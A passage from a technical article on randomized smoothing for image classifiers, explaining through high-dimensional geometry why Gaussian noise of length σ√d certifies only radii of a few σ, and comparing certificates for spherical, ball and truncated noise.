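| One third | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One half | No information | 0.29 | 0.17 |
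| 90% | No information | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A 16-by-16 patch of an ImageNet image has 768 coordinates, about 0.5% of the total, and the distance between the two noise distributions on those coordinates is 0.0012. For one of the three colour channels, which has a third of the coordinates, the distance is 0.10. A classifier that uses only the red channel could therefore give some label ten percentage points more often under one kind of noise than under the other.

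Jiang and Ma prove that the distance does not go to zero when k/d tends to a positive constant, so larger pictures make the approximation exact in the limit only if the share k/d tends to zero. Johnson proves the same for a broader class of surfaces, on which some function of the individual coordinates adds up to a fixed total. Johnson's test is the sum of that function over the first k coordinates, which for the sphere is the sum of squares. Similarly, the two descriptions of a gas agree on bounded quantities that involve a vanishing share of the molecules, but not on every event that depends on all of them. For example, the total energy is constant in one description and fluctuates in the other.

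The approximation fails when k is almost d. *A Rényi entropy interpretation of anti-concentration and noncentral sections of convex bodies* (2024) proves that dropping two coordinates from a uniform point on a sphere leaves a uniform point in the solid ball of the same radius, in two fewer dimensions. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the radius is about 194, and the remaining 150,526 coordinates have a length within 0.006 of the radius in 99% of draws. Gaussian noise in those coordinates has a length in that range less than 1% of the time, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.98.

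### All the coordinates

With every coordinate included, the total variation distance between Gaussian noise and uniform noise on the sphere is 1, the largest possible value. Uniform noise on the sphere always has length exactly σ√d, but Gaussian noise has that exact length with probability 0, because the sphere has no volume and a Gaussian gives zero probability to any set without volume.

Giving the surface some thickness hardly reduces the distance. If we let the length vary uniformly over a range of 0.01 centred on 194, the distance is still about 0.99, because the length of Gaussian noise for ImageNet falls in this range only about 1% of the time. To bring the distance close to zero, we would have to restore nearly the whole distribution of the length, which would make the noise almost Gaussian again.

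A large total variation distance means that some event separates the two kinds of noise, but useful classifiers may not respond to that event. Recognising dogs doesn't obviously require measuring whether a noisy copy lies 194.00 or 194.35 from the original. However, a certificate has to hold for every base classifier, including one that measures this distance, so noise drawn exactly from the sphere is useless for certification.

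### How far is the noise from the sphere?

Total variation doesn't distinguish a miss of 0.001 from a miss of 100, so we can instead measure how far the noise must move to reach the sphere. The nearest point on the sphere lies in the same direction as the noise vector, so the distance to it is |R − σ√d|. Because the mean length is almost exactly σ√d, the root-mean-square distance is essentially the standard deviation of the length, 0.71σ. The mean distance is 0.56σ. Jiang and Ma show that, for σ = 1, the distribution of this distance approaches that of |Z|/√2 as d grows, where Z is a standard normal variable.

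Moving each Gaussian noise vector to the nearest point on the sphere turns the noise into uniform noise on the sphere, and no other method gives a smaller root-mean-square displacement. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over all ways of pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other, so here it equals the 0.71σ already found.

1. Pair a Gaussian vector X with a point Y on the sphere in any way at all. By the triangle inequality, the distance between X and Y is at least the difference between their lengths, |‖X‖ − σ√d|.
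2. The mean square of that difference depends only on the length of Gaussian noise, so it is the same for every pairing. No pairing can have a mean square distance below it.
3. Moving X straight to its nearest point makes the distance equal to the difference in lengths every time. The resulting points are uniform on the sphere, because the direction of X is uniform. This pairing therefore reaches the lower limit.

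Ghaffari and Walker prove a more general result, in which both lengths may vary. The best pairing keeps the direction and matches the lengths by rank, pairing the longest vectors of one distribution with the longest of the other. For lengths R and S paired this way, the squared distance is E(R²) + E(S²) − 2E(RS). When S is the constant σ√d, this is the mean square of R − σ√d, as in the proof above.

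A distance of 0.71σ is comparable to a certified radius, and the two are equal when the winning label gets 76% of the votes. Moving noisy copies that far to put them on the sphere may change the labels the base classifier gives them, so the move can't be ignored in an argument about certificates.

This movement is parallel to the noise vector, which is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, such as a given perturbation. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the typical movement is 0.35 in total but 0.0009 along the perturbation, so the replacement has little effect at a flat boundary. If the boundary curved around the picture at a distance of 194, the full 0.35 would be towards or away from it.

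The distance from the noise to the sphere also limits the error for classifiers that give a smoothly varying score instead of a label. If a score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, its averages under Gaussian noise and on the sphere differ by at most 0.56σ. This maximum is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which Chatterjee and Meckes use. A score equal to the distance to the sphere reaches it, because that distance averages 0.56σ under Gaussian noise and is zero on the sphere. If the score depends on only k coordinates, their theorem limits the difference to 2kσ/(d − 1), which is about 0.01σ for the 16-by-16 patch.

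### Which questions can the approximation answer?

A trained network usually uses every pixel, so these theorems do not guarantee a small error for its votes. The error can still be small if the label depends mainly on the noise along a few directions. The table gives the largest possible error for ImageNet, and a particular classifier's error may be smaller.

| Question about the classifier | What the answer depends on | Largest error for ImageNet |
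|---|---|---|
| How often does the noise point within a given angle of a perturbation? | Direction only | None |
| How often does a noisy copy stay on one side of a flat boundary? | One coordinate | 0.000001 |
| How often does a label win if the classifier reads one 16-by-16 patch? | 768 coordinates | 0.0012 |
| How often does a label win if the classifier reads one colour channel? | A third of the coordinates | 0.10 |
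| How often does a label win if the classifier may use every pixel in any way? | All coordinates | 1 |
| What is the average of a score that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance? | Distance from the sphere | 0.56σ |
| How far is a noisy copy from the sphere? | Length only | 0.71σ (root mean square) |

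## Why does noise of length σ√d certify a radius of only a few σ?

A certificate depends only on the component of the noise along the perturbation. For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, but its component along any given perturbation has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The other components account for almost all of the length, but they cancel out in the proof.

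### The worst base classifier

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a picture x. Noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and noisy copies of the attacked picture follow the same distribution centred on x + δ. We know only that the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p_A of the copies of x. To prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its label, we have to show that the base classifier gives that label to more than half of the attacked picture's copies. Cohen and colleagues do this by finding, among all base classifiers consistent with p_A, the one that gives the label to the smallest share of those copies.

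At any point z, divide the density of the attacked picture's copies by the density of the original's copies. Each density depends only on the squared distance from its own centre. By Pythagoras, the components of z − x perpendicular to δ add the same amount to both squared distances, so they cancel. If s is the component of z − x along δ, what remains is

ratio = exp((2s‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 1, the ratio is 0.14 at s = 0, 1 at s = 0.5 (halfway between the two pictures) and 7.4 at s = 1.

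The region where the base classifier gives the winning label must contain a share p_A of the original's copies. In the worst case, it contains as few of the attacked picture's copies as possible. We can build this worst-case region by adding the points with the lowest ratio first and stopping when it holds p_A of the original's copies. Because the ratio depends only on s and increases with it, the region consists of every point with s below some threshold. This is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

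The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical tests, shows that no region is worse than the half-space. Call the half-space S, and let t be the ratio on its boundary. Any other region that holds p_A of the original's copies must leave out part of S and include an equally probable part of the space outside S. Moving the centre to x + δ multiplies the probability of the omitted part by at most t and that of the added part by more than t, so this swap can't reduce the winning label's share of the attacked picture's copies.

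The remaining step is to calculate that share for the half-space. For the original's copies, s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the threshold that gives p_A is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the attacked picture's copies, the mean of s rises to ‖δ‖, and the probability of falling below the threshold becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is greater than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

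With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the winning label's share from 99% to 91% at worst. A length of 1 can reduce it to 63%, 1.16 to 50% and 1.5 to 25%.

The formula is also tight, because the half-space is itself a possible base classifier that produces the votes we observed. For any perturbation longer than the radius, the predicted class would lose the vote if the base classifier were a half-space facing in that direction. This holds in every direction, so the votes alone can't certify any region that extends beyond the ball.

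The version with a runner-up needs a second half-space, at the far end of the same direction, where the runner-up gains the most. The shift raises the probability of this region from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the winner's reduced probability gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, this formula can certify a picture even when p_A is below one half. If p_A is 0.4 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.51σ. However, an exact confidence level for this radius is harder to obtain, because the estimates of p_A and p_B depend on each other.

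Equivalently, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Salman and colleagues are credited with rederiving the certificate from this property by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), who also extend the Neyman–Pearson argument to other noise distributions in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. The method is the same, but the likelihood ratio usually depends on more than one coordinate, so the worst region is no longer a half-space and its probability is harder to calculate.

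### Why the radius is near 1

Adding coordinates makes the noise longer, but it doesn't make noisy copies of the original any harder to tell apart from those of the attacked picture, because the best statistical test uses only s.

The size of the radius therefore depends on Φ⁻¹(p_A), which stays within a narrow range. Every p_A between 0.6 and 0.9999 gives a radius between 0.25σ and 3.7σ. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.01 would require a nearly tied vote (p_A = 0.508). A radius of 20, about a tenth of the noise length, would require the base classifier to give another label to at most about one in 10^349 noisy copies. The requirement is this extreme because the tail of the normal distribution beyond z shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2).

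If the base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, Cohen and colleagues show that the smoothed classifier agrees with the base classifier everywhere, because more than half of the noisy copies always fall on the picture's own side. The certified radius is then exactly the distance to the boundary. In this case the noise gives no protection and only helps measure that distance, which can be calculated from the share of copies that cross the boundary.

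### Random directions and the worst direction

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from the picture. The shortest perturbation that reaches it heads straight for it and has length r. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to that path. Each unit of distance along it brings the picture closer to the boundary (or takes it further away) by about |Z|/√d, where Z is a standard normal variable. To reach the boundary, the picture must therefore move a distance of about

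r√d / |Z|

even if it may move either way along the random line. The median of |Z| is 0.67, so the median distance is about 1.5r√d. For an ImageNet picture 0.5 from the boundary, that is 288.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, gave an early analysis of this gap that covered nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. They argued that networks fail under tiny adversarial perturbations but tolerate a lot of random noise because the decision boundary is close to the picture and nearly flat, and in high dimensions random noise rarely points towards it.

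Noise whose length is a fixed multiple of r almost never crosses such a boundary when d is large. The table gives the probability that Gaussian noise crosses it for two typical noise lengths.

| Data set | Noise 10 times as long as r | Noise √d times as long as r |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 in 67 million | 16% |
| ImageNet | 1 in 10^329 | 16% |

When the noise is √d times as long as r, σ equals r, so the probability is Φ(−1) in every dimension.

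Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. For flat boundaries, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about 10 times as long. They tested this on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks. The average ratio was 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, 10.5 for the MNIST network and 11.0 for the CIFAR-10 network. An attacker who controls a small part of an otherwise random perturbation can therefore still do harm.

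These results are good evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat, but the smallest subspaces in that test had 1% of the dimensions. For a single random direction, the boundary must stay flat much further out. At r = 0.5, a random direction reaches an ImageNet boundary only after moving roughly 194 sideways. Over a sideways distance w, a surface with radius of curvature ρ bends by about w²/(2ρ), so ρ must be at least 37,600 to keep the bend below 0.5. The theorem that Fawzi and colleagues prove for curved boundaries requires a radius at least ten times larger. They supported the assumption of low curvature by plotting two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The curvature estimated from one slice satisfied the theorem's condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions, but a slice may miss curvature in other directions.

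The √d ratio doesn't require spherical noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves that it holds, up to constants, for Gaussian noise and for uniform noise in linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

### How large a radius can sampling certify?

The proof assumes we know p_A, but in practice we only have a lower bound on it from a finite number of noisy copies. This limits the radius even when the base classifier gives every copy the same label.

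Suppose all n copies get the same label. If the true p_A were below α^(1/n), the chance of this happening would be below α. We can therefore use α^(1/n) as a lower bound on p_A, with at most a probability α of being wrong. The largest radius that n copies can certify is

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For large n, the bound allows an error rate of up to about ln(1/α)/n. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this rate is 0.007% and the radius is 3.81σ. The table shows how slowly the limit rises as n grows at the same α.

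| Noisy copies, all given the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.99999999931 | 6.06σ |

Accepting a greater risk of error hardly helps. Saremi and Srivastava calculate that ten billion copies and a 10% risk would certify a radius of only 6.23σ. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, processing ten billion copies of one picture would take about 127 days. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, even with the usual 100,000 copies of each.

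Because of this limit, no picture can get a radius above 1.91 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies. This is why the share of ImageNet pictures that Cohen and colleagues certified falls suddenly from 29% at a radius of 1.5 to zero at 2.0. One of their summary tables lists 19% for σ = 0.5 at a radius of 2.0, but this must be an error, since the limit rules it out.

Certifying a larger radius requires a higher noise level. To reach a radius of 3 with 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.79. The noise added to an ImageNet picture then has a length of about 305, while the picture itself has a length of about 195.

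Sampling reduces the certified radius much less when the vote is less one-sided. If p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, knowing p_A exactly would give a radius of 1.16. A typical sample of 100,000 copies gives 1.15, and a typical sample of 1,000 gives 0.99. Cutting the sample a hundredfold reduces this picture's radius by about 14%, while the limit for a unanimous vote falls by 35%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the average loss at any p_A. The formula replaces the exact confidence bound with one based on the central limit theorem, and Φ⁻¹ with a simpler function.

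### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same geometry in reverse, using a classifier's error rate under noise to work out how close its errors must be to the original input.

Suppose that the errors fill a half-space and that a share μ of the noisy copies land in it. The nearest error is then at a distance of

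σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23 in any number of dimensions. The noise has a length of about 39 for an ImageNet picture and 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the error is about 167 times closer than the noise for ImageNet and 24 times closer for CIFAR-10. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of only 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error. Intuition from three dimensions therefore wouldn't lead us to expect that a few errors in very long noise imply an error so close to the picture.

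Real errors don't fill an exact half-space. For errors of any shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell proved independently in 1975. It gives a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance h of an error:

share within h ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + h/σ)

Half-spaces reach this bound exactly, so of all error regions with the same probability, they have the fewest noisy copies nearby. Sudakov, Tsirelson and Borell based their proofs on Lévy's theorem about caps, the parts of a sphere that half-spaces cut off.

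For any classifier with an error rate of μ = 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

The inequality measures distances from the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the clean picture, which can be much farther from an error. A classifier could make an error at every point more than 38.96 from a particular ImageNet picture and nowhere else. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noise is longer than this, so the error rate is 1%. The typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean picture is 38.96 from one. The claim that a 1% error rate puts an error within 0.23 of the clean picture therefore depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

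Ford and colleagues tested that assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the network's gradient while staying within a set distance of the picture. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would lie at a distance of 2.33 times that noise level, and for most pictures the measured distance was close to this. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than measured.

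One ImageNet picture shows how rough the prediction can be. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would lie 0.246 from the picture. A search for that label found an error at a distance of 0.189, and a search that allowed any wrong label found one at only 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also searched for the error nearest to each of 1,000 noisy copies of every picture. For all five networks, the median distances to these errors were close to the maximum the isoperimetric inequality allows. They conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples isn't surprising, given how often networks misclassify noisy pictures.

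If that is right, moving errors further away mostly means making them much rarer in noise. With a flat boundary, an error rate of one in a million at σ = 0.1 still means there is an error within 0.48 of the picture. Networks have much higher error rates than this. On CIFAR-10, a network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%, which for a flat boundary means an error within 0.31.

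### What can a random-noise test show?

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that random noise is a very inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, which seems to conflict with this work. In one test, they attacked a standard ImageNet network and succeeded on 94% of the pictures. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those pictures, up to ten times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.5% of the pictures were misclassified even once.

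For a flat boundary at distance r, they prove that a random point in a ball of radius L crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − r²/L²)^(d/2)

If L is a fixed multiple of r, this bound falls exponentially as d grows. Sutton and colleagues infer that certifying robustness with random noise may need exponentially many samples. But randomized smoothing fixes σ, so the noise length grows as σ√d. Substituting L = σ√d turns the bound into approximately ½exp(−r²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on d, so the exponential growth in samples comes from using noise that is too short.

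This also resolves the apparent conflict with Ford and colleagues. At ImageNet size, their example uses noise 167 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times that distance, and noise of that length would almost never cross a flat boundary. Their tests are therefore little evidence of whether longer noise would have caused errors.

On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that random noise caused more errors than a flat boundary would predict. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes. Random noise ten times as long as the attack fooled the median network on 41% of the vulnerable test pictures, while a flat boundary at the attack's distance would give about 0.003%. However, the attack may not have found the shortest perturbation, and a flat boundary at about 60% of the attack's distance would roughly account for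 the 41%.

Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had stopped gradient-based attacks from finding errors but had not removed the errors, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A quick noise test could have revealed this problem before anyone designed a stronger attack.

The test can also raise a false alarm. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network that adversarial training had made robust to small ℓ∞ perturbations. At σ = 0.3, it labelled only 78% of noisy pictures correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes the boundary far from flat.

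Passing a noise test shows different things about the smoothed classifier and the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier correctly labels all of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.1. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.99931, so the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every perturbation shorter than 0.32. The base classifier's nearest error is also at least 0.32 away if its boundary is flat.

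Without that assumption, the test guarantees nothing about the base classifier. A classifier could be correct within 0.01 of the clean picture, wrong from there out to a distance of 30, and correct beyond that. At σ = 0.1, the length of the noise is about 38.8, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so noisy copies would practically never land where the classifier is wrong. It would pass the test with any feasible number of copies, although a perturbation of length 0.011 in any direction would make it misclassify the picture.

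## What would noise drawn exactly from the sphere certify?

Noise drawn exactly from the sphere of radius σ√d certifies nothing. Even a unanimous vote can't rule out a change of label under an arbitrarily small perturbation. Yet if the base classifier has a flat boundary, this noise gives almost the same votes as Gaussian noise, and we can calculate the distance to the boundary from those votes just as accurately. The sphere certifies nothing because it has no thickness, but a thin shell would be enough. The shell of Gaussian noise around an ImageNet picture could be ten times thinner without noticeably changing the certificate.

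### A flat boundary

Suppose the base classifier has a flat boundary at distance ρ from the picture. The boundary cuts a cap off the sphere, and p_A is the share of the sphere outside the cap. This is the probability that the component of the noise towards the boundary stays below ρ. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this component has the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. Writing Ψ for its cumulative distribution function gives

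p_A = Ψ(1/2 + ρ/(2σ√d))

Solving for the distance gives ρ = σ√d(2Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − 1). The Gaussian counterpart is p_A = Φ(ρ/σ).

| Distance to the boundary, ρ | p_A, sphere noise, d = 10 | p_A, sphere noise, d = 3,072 | p_A, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.6788 | 0.69142 | 0.69146 |
| σ | 0.8283 | 0.84131 | 0.84134 |
| 2σ | 0.9816 | 0.97726 | 0.97725 |
| 3σ | 0.999996 | 0.99866 | 0.99865 |

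With ten coordinates, the sphere has a radius of only 3.16σ, so a boundary at 3σ cuts off a tiny cap. About 1 in 235,000 noisy copies falls beyond the boundary, compared with 1 in 740 for Gaussian noise.

### Two spheres that hardly meet

The cap formula gives a certificate only if we know that the boundary is flat. Otherwise, we have to consider every base classifier that could have produced the votes.

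The noisy copies of the attacked picture x + δ lie on a sphere centred on x + δ, the same size as the one around x. Any point on both spheres is equally far from x and x + δ, so it lies on the flat surface halfway between them. In three dimensions, two such spheres meet in a circle. In d dimensions, they meet in a sphere of one dimension less, which has zero area on either sphere. A random point on one sphere therefore has probability 0 of lying on the other. The two noise distributions are mutually singular, and the total variation distance between them is 1, however short δ is.

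Suppose a base classifier labels a point correctly if it lies exactly σ√d from x and wrongly otherwise. Then p_A = 1 at x, but after any shift of x the probability of the correct label is 0, so the certified radius must be zero. The radius is also zero for a smaller p_A, because the correctly labelled region may still consist only of points on the sphere around x.

No computer can test whether a distance is exactly σ√d, but a classifier that allows a small tolerance can still fail under small perturbations. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, suppose the classifier is correct only when the distance from x is within 0.0001 of σ√d, which is about 194. All the sphere noise around x then gets the correct label. A perturbation of length 0.06 reduces the share that gets the correct label to below one half, and one of length 1 reduces it to about 2%.

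### How thick must the shell be?

Gaussian noise is safe from this classifier because its length varies. Let ε be a noise vector of length R, with component s along δ. The distance from x to the corresponding noisy copy of the attacked picture is

‖δ + ε‖ = √(R² + 2s‖δ‖ + ‖δ‖²) ≈ R + (2s‖δ‖ + ‖δ‖²)/(2R)

Since s is typically about σ and R is about σ√d, the perturbation changes the distance by about ‖δ‖/√d. For an ImageNet image at σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 1, the mean and standard deviation of this change are both about 0.0026. That is far smaller than the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise's length, which is 0.35. If the base classifier used only the distance from x, the perturbation could therefore alter its vote shares by at most about 0.3 percentage points. If the classifier instead divided the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, the top class's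 share could fall by 36 points, from 99% to 63%.

The perturbations that matter have lengths comparable to σ, so the shell must be much thicker than σ/√d. At σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.018 for MNIST, 0.009 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0013 for ImageNet. The length of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation √(d/2) times the threshold, or 20 times for MNIST, 39 for CIFAR-10 and 274 for ImageNet.

### A rule for radial noise

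The same reasoning gives an approximate certificate for any radially symmetric noise whose length has a smooth density h concentrated near some value r. At distance s from the origin, the density of the noise is h(s) divided by the area of the sphere of radius s, which is proportional to sᵈ⁻¹. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) uses this formula to study noise for differential privacy.

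Take a point at distance R from the original picture and R′ from the attacked one, and let s be its component along δ, measured from the original. The density of the attacked picture's copies divided by that of the original's is

ratio = (R/R′)^(d−1) · h(R′)/h(R)

The two distances are related by R′² = R² − 2s‖δ‖ + ‖δ‖². When d is large and R is close to r, the first factor is approximately

exp((2s‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²) / (2r²/d))

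This is exactly the ratio for Gaussian noise with noise level r/√d, although we didn't assume the noise was Gaussian. The ratio comes entirely from the growth of volume with distance.

The second factor is close to 1 if h hardly changes over a distance of ‖δ‖/√d. The ratio then depends only on s, and the worst region is again nearly a half-space. Since s is approximately normal with standard deviation r/√d, the rule is

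certified radius ≈ (r/√d) Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The shell has to be thin compared with r, so that one value of r describes nearly all the noise, but thick compared with r/d, which equals the threshold σ/√d. For ImageNet with r = 194, this leaves a wide range of thicknesses between 0.0013 and 194. Gaussian noise has a shell thickness of 0.35, which is well inside that range.

We can see what happens below the threshold by giving the noise a normally distributed length with standard deviation w. For a very short perturbation, the second factor multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by 1 + Vσ/(w√d), where V is a standard normal variable independent of s. When the vote is nearly tied, the winning label can lose at most half the average absolute value of this logarithm. The certified radius is therefore divided by the average of |1 + Vσ/(w√d)|. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this gives the following values.

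| Standard deviation of the length, w | Multiple of σ/√d | Certified radius for a nearly tied vote, compared with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 274 | 100% |
| 0.013 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.0013 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.00013 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

#### Other exponents

We can test the rule on a natural family of noise distributions with density proportional to exp(−(‖ε‖/λ)^a), where a = 2 gives Gaussian noise. If we choose λ to keep the shell's radius near σ√d, the standard deviation of the noise's length is about σ/√a. A larger a therefore makes the shell thinner, but a has to be comparable with d before the thickness falls to σ/√d.

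In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derive a certificate for this family, assuming that d is much larger than the exponent. They obtain the cap formula above, which does not depend on a. They first use the smooth density to find the worst region, then treat the length as constant when calculating that region's probability. These steps can't be reversed, because once the length is constant there is no density from which to find the worst region.

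For a = 1, Yang and colleagues have a closed formula that doesn't treat the length as constant:

radius = λ(d − 1) arctanh(1 − 2Ψ⁻¹(1 − p_A))

With d = 3,072, p_A = 0.99 and the same mean squared length as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, noise drawn from the sphere certifies a radius of 1.1631, compared with 1.1632 from the Gaussian rule.

#### The same effect in differential privacy

Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) prove a related result about privacy in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*. When the answer to a query is a long list of numbers, many kinds of log-concave noise hide a change in the database almost exactly as well as Gaussian noise of a suitable strength. The theorem allows exceptions for a vanishing share of the directions in which the answer could change. Radially symmetric noise can have no exceptions because it is the same in every direction.

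One condition of the theorem is that the gradient of the log-density has nearly the same length at almost every noise vector. For the shell whose noise vectors have normally distributed length, the gradient's length is about |d/r + V/w|. This is nearly constant only if w is much larger than r/d, which gives the same thickness threshold.

Dong and colleagues measure the strength of the noise by its Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-density along a direction. Noise with less Fisher information hides a change better. They prove that the Fisher information multiplied by the mean squared length is at least d, with equality for Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise is the best choice by this measure for a given mean squared length. For the noise with a = 1, the product is d + 1. At the same mean squared length, this noise hides a change slightly less well, equivalent in CIFAR-10's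 dimension to lowering the Gaussian noise level by 0.016%, which is far too little to notice in pictures.

### Noise from a solid ball

Uniform noise in a solid ball of radius σ√d also has nearly constant length, because almost all the ball's volume lies just under the surface. But the rule fails for this noise. A random point lies about σ/√d below the surface on average, so the shell is only as thick as the threshold. The shell also has a sharp outer edge, where the density of the length drops from its highest value to zero.

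The density is constant inside the ball, so the votes say nothing about which part of it contains the correctly labelled points. We can find the certificate from the overlap between the ball around the original picture and the ball around the attacked one:

1. The flat surface halfway between the two centres divides the overlap into two equal caps. Each cap begins at a distance of ‖δ‖/2 from the centre of one ball.
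2. One coordinate of a random point in the ball is approximately normal with standard deviation σ, so each cap holds a share Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ) of the ball. The overlap is twice that.
3. In the worst case, the base classifier is wrong everywhere outside the original ball, and all the points that the shift removes had the winning label. The winning label's share falls from p_A to p_A − 1 + 2Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ).

Setting this share equal to one half gives

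certified radius ≈ 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/4 + p_A/2)

Yang and colleagues give the exact version, with a Beta distribution in place of the normal one.

| p_A | Certified radius, Gaussian noise | Certified radius, ball noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.05σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.32σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.35σ |
| 1 | No limit | 1.35σ |

At σ = 0.5, ball noise can't certify a radius above 0.67, even if every point in the ball gets the same label. A classifier that is correct inside the ball and wrong outside it reaches this limit.

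The overlap of the two balls, 2Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ), is the same as the overlap of two Gaussian distributions whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, so the total variation distances are also the same. A certificate based only on total variation distance would therefore be the same for Gaussian noise and ball noise. Gaussian noise certifies more because its density ratio changes gradually, so only a small part of the noise lies where the attacker gains most.

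*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) shows how weak this certificate is when the perturbation is a fixed fraction of the ball's radius. When the perturbation is a tenth of the radius, the two balls share about 0.6% of their volume in CIFAR-10's dimension and a fraction of about 10^−83 in ImageNet's. The ball is so large that a tenth of its radius is many times σ.

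*Certified Adversarial Robustness Under the Bounded Support Set* (Kou, Zheng and Wang, 2022) also proves negative results for uniform noise in balls, using total variation and Wasserstein distances. Yang and colleagues had certified ball noise two years earlier by calculating the overlap. Kou and colleagues nevertheless describe their framework as the first that can analyse noise confined to a bounded region, because earlier methods relied on likelihood ratios.

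### Gaussian noise without its extremes

A sharp edge does little harm if little of the noise lies near it. Suppose we draw Gaussian noise and redraw any sample that falls outside a shell around the picture. If the shell contains a fraction 1 − η of the Gaussian noise, the total variation distance between the truncated and original distributions is η.

A simple argument limits how much of the certificate we lose. Let p_A be the winning label's share under truncated noise:

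1. Before truncation, the winning label has at least a share (1 − η)p_A of the Gaussian noise.
2. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, it still has at least Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − η)p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), by the usual Gaussian argument.
3. Truncating the noise around the attacked picture removes at most η from this share. What remains must exceed half of 1 − η, so the label is safe if its share before truncation is above (1 + η)/2.

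The certified radius is therefore at least

σ[Φ⁻¹((1 − η)p_A) − Φ⁻¹((1 + η)/2)]

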